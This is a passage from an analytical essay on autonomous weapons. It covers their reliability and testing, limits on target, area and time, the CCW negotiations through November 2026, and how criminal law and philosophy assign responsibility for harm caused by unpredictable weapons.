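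These rates look better when compared with those of human pilots. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that, according to a Ukrainian official in 2024, hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%. The figures come from different drones, years and jamming conditions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of AI. Still, defenders of tested reliability can fairly insist on comparing a weapon's combat record with that of its alternatives. Jamming lowered human pilots' hit rates too, and software that needs no radio link may be less affected when conditions change.

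AI targeting also makes mistakes that a human pilot probably would not. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. The technology has improved since the Lancet footage, but the published hit rates are not broken down by terrain, speed or weather, and a user would need those figures to predict the outcome of the next attack.

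### How far better testing can narrow the gap

The Department of Defense recommends testing weapon systems with a series of methods because none is sufficient alone. Testers begin with separate components, such as a camera and its recognition software, then move to larger assemblies and whole systems. Simulations can run through trillions of scenarios, but only by simplifying them. Exercises with real equipment are far more accurate, but they are slow, expensive and limited to a few situations.

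Simulation and live trials can each partly make up for the other's weakness. A simulation might suggest that the recogniser performs poorly in clutter, and testers could then run their live trials there. In the earlier example, moving trials from open ground to clutter would quickly reduce the ten-point margin of error on the 79%. Staged testing can thus establish rates for many previously untested conditions. It can't do this for snow if nobody puts snow in the simulation, or if the simulated snow differs from real snow in a way that affects the recogniser but that people don't notice.

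Monitoring during use catches some problems that testers missed. An onboard monitor checks what the weapon is about to do and can stop it. Suppose four-fifths of the vehicles are in clutter and the rest are in the open, a mix on which the recogniser was 83% accurate overall. The monitor detects 80% of the cluttered scenes and makes the weapon hold fire, with no false alarms in the open. Of every 100 vehicles, the weapon now classifies only 36, 20 in the open and 16 in clutter, and gets about 90% of them right. Accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but the weapon holds fire on the other 64 vehicles.

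Whether that is worthwhile depends on the mission, and the calculation assumes that the monitor can detect unfamiliar scenes. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning users when a system reaches the limits of its intended conditions, but caution that those limits may be hard to detect. They call validating those conditions an open research question.

Combat itself provides the most realistic data. An earlier Helsing drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first, but a Ukrainian sergeant told DW that the drone hit more than half of its targets in his sector after the company responded to feedback. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI on half a million hours of drone footage from the war (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). That should help a good deal with Ukrainian fields, Russian vehicles and the tricks both armies have tried so far,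 but less in a desert or against another enemy. The footage also provides less evidence than its length suggests, because successive seconds of video show nearly the same scene.

Frequent updates make a weapon's record less useful. Suppose an army flies 100 missions a month and updates the software every month. Even with no failures, each version's record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%, unless engineers can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. The problem is worse for weapons that learn during use. But the Department of Defense points out that a system that never changes may respond predictably to enemy action, which an enemy can exploit. An army may therefore have to update a weapon to keep it effective, even if some of its test record no longer applies.

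After the Patriot shootdowns, the US Army added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers these changes important, but he wrote in 2017 that training was still too short for such a complex job. The Army learned these lessons from shootdowns that killed three people. Field data might justify using a weapon in conditions where it has already been used many times, but it cannot justify the first use in new conditions.

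Field data from a large number of flights can support strong claims. If 10,000 drones flew and none hit an ambulance, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such strikes below 0.03% for similar missions. An armed force could make this claim only if it had checked what every drone hit, including those that missed their targets. At a success rate of 80%, 2,000 of the drones would have missed, and the success rate does not show where they came down.

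## Whether limits on target, area and time can make up for unpredictability

An army that cannot fully predict a weapon can test it better, but it can also restrict where, when and against what it uses the weapon. In the bus case, the user activated the munition at six in the morning, and it struck at nine. If the user had set it to shut down after an hour, the commuters would have lived, although the munition would have been no more reliable and no better understood. It is difficult to work out how much a limit can help in this way.

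### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues divide the possible limits into controls on the weapon, controls on its environment, and supervision. Their joint report for SIPRI and the ICRC draws on a 2019 workshop in Stockholm. Some experts there thought technology would eventually overcome the legal difficulties with autonomous weapons, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Both groups agreed that users need at least these three forms of control.

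Users can control the weapon by narrowing its target profile, confining it to an area, shortening its search or giving it fewer munitions. They can also list places it must not strike, such as hospitals, and add a mechanism that shuts it down if it malfunctions or strays. These limits mainly make the weapon's effects more predictable. The user of a weapon that attacks only tanks may not know which tank it will hit, but has less reason to worry about other vehicles.

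Controlling the environment mostly means keeping civilians out of it. Navies can declare exclusion zones, and armies can put up fences and warning signs, as they already do around some minefields and air defence systems. These measures make a weapon's effects more predictable. They can also improve technical predictability, because a weapon is more likely to perform as it did in tests if its surroundings resemble the test range.

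Supervision mainly improves operational predictability. An operator who watches the weapon may anticipate its next action, if only by a few seconds, and can stop a strike that nobody foresaw at activation. Operators may also learn to understand a weapon by watching it, but they need some understanding at the start to notice when it behaves oddly. They also need a radio link that the enemy cannot jam.

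Supervision also takes more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this formula, one drone with one payload needs three people, and twenty such drones need 41. An army that buys autonomous munitions to use fewer operators is unlikely to assign that many. Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to require all three forms of control, with tighter limits on target, area and time where supervision is likely to fail.

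They write that these measures can "reduce or at least compensate for" unpredictability. A measure reduces unpredictability if it lets the user foresee more, and compensates for it if it only makes a surprise less damaging, for example through a smaller warhead. Neither makes the weapon itself more reliable, although a limit can keep it in conditions where it rarely fails.

### What limits do to the expected harm

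Suppose a group of munitions searches an area and strikes every vehicle it identifies as a tank. If d is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, A the area, t the time in hours, and q the share of civilian vehicles that the munitions mistake for tanks, then:

expected mistaken strikes = d × A × t × q

In the table, d is 0.5, and tanks are spread over the area and period in the same way as civilian vehicles. The user has good reason to think q is 1%, but a hidden fault could make it 50%.

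| Limits | Civilian vehicles encountered | Tanks encountered | Mistaken strikes if q is 1% | Mistaken strikes if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² for two hours | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 5 km² for half an hour | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.625 |
| 20 km² for two hours, with roadblocks that stop 95% of civilian traffic | 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The tighter limits in the second row compensate for the user's ignorance of the weapon by reducing the worst case from ten mistaken strikes to less than one. The user still knows no more about the munitions than in the first row, and the two forecasts differ by the same factor of fifty.

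They have also cut the number of tanks by the same factor. If the munitions hit every tank and q is 50%, civilians suffer 56% of the strikes in each of the first two rows. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, so shrinking an attack does not necessarily make it more lawful. The roadblocks lower the civilian share to 6% because they keep out civilian vehicles but not tanks. A user who can pick an area that holds tanks and hardly any civilians gets a similar benefit.

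Time limits have another advantage that the formula leaves out, which is that they give the user's knowledge at activation less time to go out of date. If a vehicle that soldiers have borrowed has a 10% chance of returning to civilian use in any given hour, the chance that it is still a military objective after t hours is 0.9ᵗ, which is 95% after half an hour, 81% after two hours and 28% after twelve. A short flight therefore reduces unpredictability in this case, even if the munition's recogniser never makes a mistake.

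This assumes that the user knows what to limit. An officer who believed that the recogniser trained on camouflage netting had learned to identify tanks would see no reason to keep it away from trucks with netting. Limits can make up for not knowing how often a weapon fails or how its software works, but choosing good ones is hard without some functional understanding.

### Two invented munitions

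SIPRI asked experts to draw such limits at an exercise in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024. Bruun names 22 participants in her account, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as experts from civil society, universities and the ICRC. The participants first considered whether each weapon was acceptable at all, and then what restrictions its use would need on a particular mission.

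SIPRI invented two loitering munitions for the exercise, both intended mainly for places where a person could not communicate with them after activation. Alpha-100 searches up to 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and attacks tanks and other armoured vehicles. It uses written rules to compare each object's shape, heat and height with a library of targets. It recognises targets with 85% accuracy in open ground and clear weather, but only 65% in clutter, and it cannot recognise civilian objects or people. Beta-100 attacks people. It flies for up to 20 minutes and uses a learned model to look for anyone who is visibly armed and in uniform.

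SIPRI then varied the software, targets and surroundings.

| Version | What it attacks | Accuracy in good conditions | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100, with written rules | Tanks and armoured vehicles | 85% | Most tolerated its use against tanks where there were no civilians |
| Alpha-500, with a learned model | The same | 95% | About half rejected machine learning in itself |
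| Alpha-500 with more targets | Also pick-up trucks with mounted turrets | 88% | All wanted much stricter controls, and more than half rejected such targets altogether |
| Beta-100 | Armed people in uniform, in trenches | 85% | They split evenly |
| Beta-100 with behaviour recognition | Civilians taking part in the fighting | 85% | All found it unacceptable |

Another version of Beta-100 used facial recognition to target senior officers in cities. One passage of Bruun's text calls the munition that targets trucks "variation 1", but her diagram and annex call it variation 2.

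Participants objected to attacks on trucks because a truck, unlike a tank, may not remain a military objective for the whole flight. The same concern applies in the bus case. Those who would still allow attacks on trucks wanted strict limits on place, duration and scale. Some thought an autonomous weapon could be the better choice, depending on the alternative.

Targeting people in trenches raised a harder problem, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated. Some participants thought that nobody could translate all the signs of surrender or injury into data. Others replied that the user makes the judgement at activation, and that existing practice allows some delay before a strike.

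### Accuracy and machine learning

Many participants rejected an accuracy of 85% in any context. Others said that whether it was acceptable depended on the target, the surroundings, the alternatives and how the weapon failed. Some, for example, would accept a failure rate of 15% if a munition that failed to recognise a target hit the ground without harming anyone. The outright rejections are a little puzzling, because most participants tolerated Alpha-100 against tanks away from civilians. Perhaps some judged the choice of target separately from the accuracy figure.

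They agreed that an accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. This rule seems too simple. A recogniser that missed half of all tanks but never mistook a bus or anything else for one would score 50% in a test consisting only of tanks. Negotiators who want a numerical threshold would do better to limit how often a weapon mistakes protected people and objects for targets.

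The update from Alpha-100 to Alpha-500 raised accuracy from 85% to 95%, which cut errors by two thirds, but made the weapon less predictable. About half of the participants rejected the Alpha-500 because they thought machine learning would prevent users from understanding the weapon well enough to foresee and control what it did. The other half thought that strict limits on time and area could make up for the unpredictability.

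The scenario gave both sides little information. It quantified the gain in accuracy but not the loss of predictability. SIPRI also changed the intended setting along with the software, from an unpopulated combat zone for Alpha-100 to an area between two villages for Alpha-500. Some of the resistance to machine learning may therefore have been to using the weapon near civilians, although Bruun reports that many objected to the method itself.

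Bruun first writes that most participants considered it inherently impermissible for a weapon to keep learning to recognise targets after activation, and then that everyone seemed to agree. This view fits the formula above. A limit on area or time caps the number of civilian vehicles a weapon encounters, but q can change during the flight if the weapon is still learning.

### Tracing responsibility

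The participants also disagreed on whether tracing responsibility requires explainability. About half would have prohibited the munitions with learned models because investigators could not trace possible violations of the law through them. The rest replied that IHL does not require explainability, and that clear roles and limits on use are enough to identify the people responsible. The United States denies that IHL requires tracing at all, while Austria has proposed that those who authorise the use of a weapon must be able to trace its results back to human agency.

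The participants who separated traceability from explainability were right, because records can identify the people behind each decision even if nobody can explain the model. The half who disagreed also had a point, because once records have identified those people, investigators may still need to know why the model failed to tell which of them made the mistake.

Everyone seemed to agree that using a weapon is highly problematic without a way to trace earlier decisions, including those made in programming and testing. Several participants added that governments need to be able to trace strikes for political reasons, because they have to justify their use of force to their citizens.

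### One source of unpredictability at a time

For many participants, whether a weapon was acceptable depended on the combination of features. Bruun distinguishes three things that can be unpredictable: the system, such as one with a learned model; the target, such as a truck that may return to civilian use; and the environment, such as one where civilians may be present. Most participants found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, when more than one of these was unpredictable.

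The formula for mistaken strikes helps to explain why. If the user is sure that the munitions will encounter at most one civilian vehicle, even an error rate of 50% gives an average of no more than 0.5 mistaken strikes. If the user is sure that the error rate is at most 1%, an encounter with 20 civilian vehicles gives an average of no more than 0.2. If the user is sure of neither, 20 vehicles and a 50% error rate are both possible, and the average could be ten. A limit on one factor compensates for uncertainty about the other only if the user can be sure that the limit will hold.

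Counting sources of unpredictability is a crude test. It gives the same score to a well-tested learned model in the open sea and a rule-based weapon in a crowded market, because each has one unpredictable feature. It also only roughly matches what the participants thought. Half of them would have allowed Beta-100 in the trenches, even though it combined a learned model with targets who might surrender.

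These results show how a small group of specialists reasoned, but are weak evidence of what governments in general would accept. Bruun describes reactions with words like "many" and "about half", without vote counts. Most participants were IHL lawyers, and she notes that they often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them. Some delegations also had more time and staff to prepare than others. She warns that discussing restrictions on a weapon can make it seem acceptable to people who think it should not exist.

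The participants found it easier to agree on what users should know than on which weapons to ban. Users should know what triggers the weapon, how often it fails in different surroundings and what data its developers trained it on. They should also have up-to-date knowledge of how civilians move in and around the target area. Users need both this functional understanding of the weapon and knowledge of the surroundings to set sensible limits.

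### Whether to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians

The simplest limit on the environment would be a ban on using autonomous weapons where civilians are present. According to Bruun, the United States objected in 2023 that this could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective". If an army has to defend a populated area, an autonomous weapon with better accuracy and a smaller warhead may endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives. Some participants in Stockholm similarly preferred tight limits on time and area to a ban, or would have accepted more risk for a target of high military value.

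Supporters of a ban replied that even if some such uses are lawful, they are too few to outweigh the general risk of excessive harm. Whether they are right depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that an autonomous weapon saves s civilian lives compared with the alternative when it works well, costs h extra lives when it goes badly wrong, and goes wrong in a share p of uses. A ban saves lives overall if:

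p × h > (1 − p) × s

If s is 2 and h is 30, a ban saves lives once more than about 6% of uses go badly wrong. Supporters of a ban presumably worry that armed forces will overestimate s and underestimate p, and that worry is reasonable when each force judges its own weapons.

Some of the benefits cited in the American argument also do not depend on autonomy. A remotely controlled weapon can also have a small warhead and accurate guidance, and its operator can call off the strike if a family walks into the street. Many participants would have allowed autonomous functions in populated areas only with real-time supervision and the ability to intervene. The American argument is strongest where supervision is impossible, for example when rockets are falling on a town too quickly for a human crew to respond. A ban with an exception for defence against incoming munitions would address much of that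 argument.

### What the negotiators wrote

The governmental experts in Geneva had to turn such arguments into wording that every state could accept. Their chair revised the draft, known as the rolling text, between meetings. Under an earlier version, states were to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Those words are missing from the version of 18 December 2025, and Human Rights Watch asked for their return in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1*, the chair had said that the December changes concerned key topics on which delegations had diverged, which suggests that the four adjectives were controversial.

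The December version is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It records only provisional agreement and treats the properties quite differently from one another.

| Property | What the December text provides | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of effects | No use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Prohibition |
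| Understandability | Testing and training so that people understand the weapons' "capabilities and limitations"; "understandable human-machine interfaces" | States "should" |
| Reliability | No mention by name, but testing in realistic simulations | States "should" |
| Traceability | No mention by name, but effective mechanisms for investigating incidents | States "must" |

This text makes only the predictability of a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. States should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control those effects, "including by" restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The negotiators thus provisionally accepted that limits on use can make effects foreseeable when the weapon's design does not. Under another clause, which resembles the near-consensus in Stockholm, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly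 change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

Leaving out the four adjectives was probably an improvement in one respect, since "reliable" describes how a weapon functions and makes little sense when applied to its effects. The December wording also avoids implying that a gun crew at sea must be able to explain a learned model before using it. But it contains less about the machine, and a state could read it as allowing an unreliable weapon as long as the area was empty enough.

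The chair issued another version on 5 June 2026 and a draft of the group's final report on 7 July, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The July draft restored the properties. According to the ICRC's August comments, one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapons' "operation and functioning", whereas the deleted passage had applied the same four terms to their effects. The July draft also kept the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, so it covered both the weapons' effects and how they work.

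That division is clearer, but it again raises the question of how much explanation is enough. On 2 September, one delegation acknowledged that other states considered it important to include "predictable" and "explainable", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. It said the terms were difficult to use because they had separate technical meanings, and that what mattered was for the system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. By this standard, the gun at sea might need very little explanation, while a weapon on a village road might need much more.

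The same delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the paragraph on simulations. Without it, a state could meet the requirement with simulations that leave out the snow, clutter or civilian traffic of the intended battlefield. At the group's last session, negotiators considered changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, and the final report completed a mandate that had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

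The ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wanted two more limits on targets. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The earlier December text included a request that states restrict use to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as the same restriction, but the July draft left this out.

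Restoring the rule that users may attack only objects that are military by nature would deal with the bus case. A user could not lawfully send a munition after buses at all, and so would not need to know the timetable. But an army would also be unable to use autonomous weapons against trucks that enemy soldiers are driving. More than half of the participants in Stockholm were willing to accept this restriction.

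### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, instead suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

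The conference adopted neither proposal because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus and Russia still objected after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Early on 21 November, the conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

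The mandate leaves the wording on predictability and the other properties open, and under the consensus rule any state can block wording it dislikes. For now, the law sets no specific maximum for how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long. Commanders have to derive those limits from the general rules on attacks and their own armed forces' instructions.

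## What blame requires a person to have known

A commander who lets a munition operate over too large an area or fly for too long may break the rules on attacks without committing a crime. Whether a court can convict the commander, or others can fairly blame them, depends largely on what they knew or should have known when they activated the munition. Criminal law has fairly exact standards for that knowledge. Philosophers have argued for over twenty years about whether autonomous machines could cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

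### Degrees of foresight

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove a state of mind as well as an act. The SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes the states of mind that criminal law distinguishes, although their definitions vary between countries.

Suppose a user activates a munition that destroys a civilian bus. The user had direct intent if they aimed to kill the passengers, and indirect intent if they had a different aim but were practically certain the passengers would die. A reckless user knew of a risk to civilians and took it without justification. Many European courts use a related idea, dolus eventualis, where the accused foresaw the likely harm and accepted it or was indifferent to it. A negligent user did not foresee the harm, but a reasonably careful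 person in the same position would have.

The table shows what each standard requires for the crime of attacking civilians under two treaties, Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute. The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, set up the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| State of mind | What the user must have foreseen | Property it concerns | Enough under Additional Protocol I? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
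|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | A strike on civilians, as the aim | None in particular | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | That a strike on civilians was practically certain | Predictability of effects, to a high degree | Yes | Yes |
| Dolus eventualis | That such a strike was likely | Predictability of effects, as a known risk | Yes, on the usual reading | Disputed |
| Recklessness | That such a strike might happen | Predictability of effects, as a known risk | Yes, on the usual reading | No, according to many scholars |
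| Negligence | Nothing, but a careful user would have seen the risk | Whatever the user could have learned, including what triggers the weapon | No | No |

No standard in the table depends on how reliable the weapon actually was. A high failure rate makes a user reckless only if the user knew about it. A user also does not commit a crime merely by being unable to explain how a neural network recognises vehicles.

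Functional understanding matters less directly. A user who does not know what triggers a weapon may not see a risk, in which case they cannot be reckless about it. Under a negligence standard, the user may be at fault for that same ignorance, because they had a duty to find out. If a court can punish recklessness but not negligence, users therefore have some reason not to learn too much about their weapons.

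Unpredictability can also protect the accused, since a user who can hardly predict what a weapon will do is unlikely to be practically certain that it will hit civilians. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, worries that this could make the mental element hard to prove even against people who use learning systems to commit crimes on purpose. That seems less of a problem if the prosecution can prove that purpose, for example from messages in which the user identifies the target.

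### The dispute over recklessness

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to attack civilians "intentionally". Its general rule on mental states, Article 30, requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A user who thinks only that a munition might hit a bus does not meet the second condition, because they are not aware that it will.

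According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the Germain Katanga case, when it declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it. Bo and colleagues describe the law as less settled. Many scholars think Article 30 excludes recklessness, but they disagree on whether it also excludes dolus eventualis and whether "intentionally" in the article on war crimes means the same as "intent and knowledge".

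Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes this to include a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also counted recklessness as wilful, and both the commentary and the tribunal excluded ordinary negligence. The same user with the same knowledge could therefore be guilty in a national court that follows the protocol but not guilty at the ICC.

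This old dispute matters more for autonomous weapons because users seldom know exactly what the weapons will hit. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Few users would want that. A user at fault is more likely to have seen that civilians were mixed in with military targets, dismissed the risk and carried on.

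Bo also points out that neither treaty makes it a separate crime to launch an attack that fails to distinguish between civilians and military targets. International courts have prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians, but the two are different because someone who does not care what they hit is not aiming at civilians. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime under either treaty, although a court may treat it as evidence of the accused's intent.

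In her 2021 article *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo argues that accepting recklessness or dolus eventualis would better capture what is wrong with knowingly risking civilian lives. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, so a commander who had weighed the danger properly should have a defence. This answers the objection that every commander takes such risks and that the proportionality rule permits some of them. In practice, though, judges who have seen pictures of the bus might overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

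The same article concedes that even a lower standard would often not be enough. Recklessness requires the accused to have noticed the risk, and working with automated systems changes what people notice. An operator whose screen has been right 200 times in a row may stop considering that it could be wrong. This can also make negligence harder to prove, since a careful person in the same position might have stopped considering it too.

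An operator supervising a weapon may also err by failing to act. If an operator sees the munition turn towards a bus and does nothing, it is unclear whether that counts as attacking the bus. In most national legal systems, courts can treat an omission as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute removed a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the removal implies. An omission also requires that the operator could have intervened, which excludes an operator with two seconds' warning and a broken radio link.

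### Commanders and governments

A commander who orders a strike on civilians can be guilty of that crime directly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies this doctrine to military commanders who knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the doctrine might seem to allow liability without the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires.

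Bo and colleagues explain that command responsibility may not apply because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A weapon has no intentions and nobody can punish it, although some writers compare it to a subordinate. If the subordinate is the human operator, the prosecution first has to prove that the operator had the required intent. An operator who carelessly sends a munition after a bus has committed no crime under the Rome Statute, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

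When an operator has committed a crime, the commander's responsibility depends partly on how much the commander had a duty to find out. Some lawyers think commanders must keep up with the technology, so that one who knew a software update would make a weapon more accurate, and did not install it, could be negligent. That duty is sensible, but neglecting it mainly shows carelessness about the weapon, whereas command responsibility concerns carelessness about subordinates' crimes.

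Developers are even harder to convict. A court could treat them as having assisted a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A developer who hides a known fault to win a contract does so for money, which does not meet that requirement. War crimes must also be connected to an armed conflict, and much of a developer's work takes place before one begins.

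States face a different test. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The general rules do not require proof that any official acted intentionally or carelessly, but the particular obligation may, so a state's liability can still depend on what people intended or foresaw. Some lawyers think the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks, in which case an honest mistake would not breach it. An attack by someone indifferent to whether the target was civilian could still breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The proportionality rule depends on the harm that the attackers could expect.

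The United States and Switzerland disagree about malfunctions, though their positions partly overlap. The United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including when these result from malfunctions or other unexpected outcomes. Since Switzerland also refers to "unlawful acts", a state could still argue that a particular accident was not one.

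Some breaches do not depend on what anyone foresaw about a particular strike. A party to Additional Protocol I breaks its obligations if it fields a new weapon without a legal review, and so does a state that does not instruct its forces in IHL. A state that commits a wrongful act must make full reparation for the injury it caused. Bo and colleagues warn that it may be hard to show that a state did too little, because few agreed standards exist for what a review or training must include.

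### The responsibility gap

Whichever treaty applies, most people would hesitate to morally blame someone for a result they could neither predict nor control. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by describing in a manual what the machine will do. If a candle burns down the house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

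This division does not work for machines that keep learning. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the robot to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks society must either live with this gap in responsibility or stop using such machines, and he does not consider stopping realistic.

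His argument is strongest for machines like the robot pet that change during use. If a recogniser does not change during use, its makers can at least describe its measured behaviour in a manual. It also seems more realistic to forgo learning during use in weapons than in robot pets or lifts. At a 2022 workshop that SIPRI held for its report, government representatives said that some states had declared they would never deploy weapons that learn during use.

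Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, no one can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon makes its own decisions, the only candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. None of them can justly bear the responsibility.
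4. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. He thinks the least people owe their enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He thinks landmines fail this test because no one takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

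*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". In Sparrow's main example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

No weapon that compares shapes with a target profile has reasons of that kind. Sparrow writes that weapons which merely find their way to a target after launch raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. But he thinks unpredictability is enough on its own to raise difficult questions, so a version of his argument can apply to simpler weapons. The word "typically" in the first premise also matters, because he accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, and he does not think it is wrong to use a weapon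 merely because it sometimes causes one.

### Blame for taking the risk

The most direct reply is that a person who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is to blame for taking the risk. Suppose someone drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway at night. They cannot predict whether a brick will hit a car, or which one, and they cannot control the brick once they let go. We would still blame them, because it is enough that they foresaw that someone might die.

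This reply seems right in some cases, and it shows that Sparrow's officer may be more to blame than Sparrow allows. But it depends on the user knowing that the weapon is unpredictable. The officer whose recogniser had learned to look for camouflage netting did not know this, because its test record was excellent. The reply also depends on the risk being unjustified. Nobody thinks bridge builders are killers merely because they know that workers may die.

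Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a responsibility gap rests on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He rejects that assumption and thinks superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command. Authority over a weapon matters, since the commander could have kept it on the ground. But a commander whom the testers had misled would control whether to launch the weapon without knowing what would happen if it flew.

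In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of "meaningful human control" that combines control and knowledge in two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

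The strike on the bus that soldiers were using at six in the morning and commuters at nine failed the tracking condition, because the user wanted to hit soldiers and the munition did not respond when the soldiers got off. If the user knew about this limitation and launched the munition anyway, the strike could still meet the tracing condition, and the user would be the person to blame.

Tracing is more demanding than traceability as defined earlier. A log that identifies who activated a weapon provides traceability even if that person had no idea what it would do. Tracing is still difficult when knowledge is split among several people. An engineer may know that the recogniser fires at netting, while an officer knows that local farmers put netting over their trucks. Unless someone combines these facts, neither person knows enough to foresee a strike on a farmer's truck. The fault may then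 lie with whoever should have made sure they talked.

### Agreeing to answer for it

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest closing the gap by having a person accept responsibility in advance. They would attach this responsibility to a prestigious office, whose holder would answer for what the machine does even with no other causal link to its actions.

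In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard called a related idea the "moral gambit". In this gambit, people who design, develop or deploy an unpredictable weapon hope that it will cause no unintended harm, but accept moral responsibility if it does. This responsibility is meaningful only if others assign it fairly and the person accepts it as a judgement of their own character. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is permissible with non-lethal autonomous weapons but not with lethal ones.

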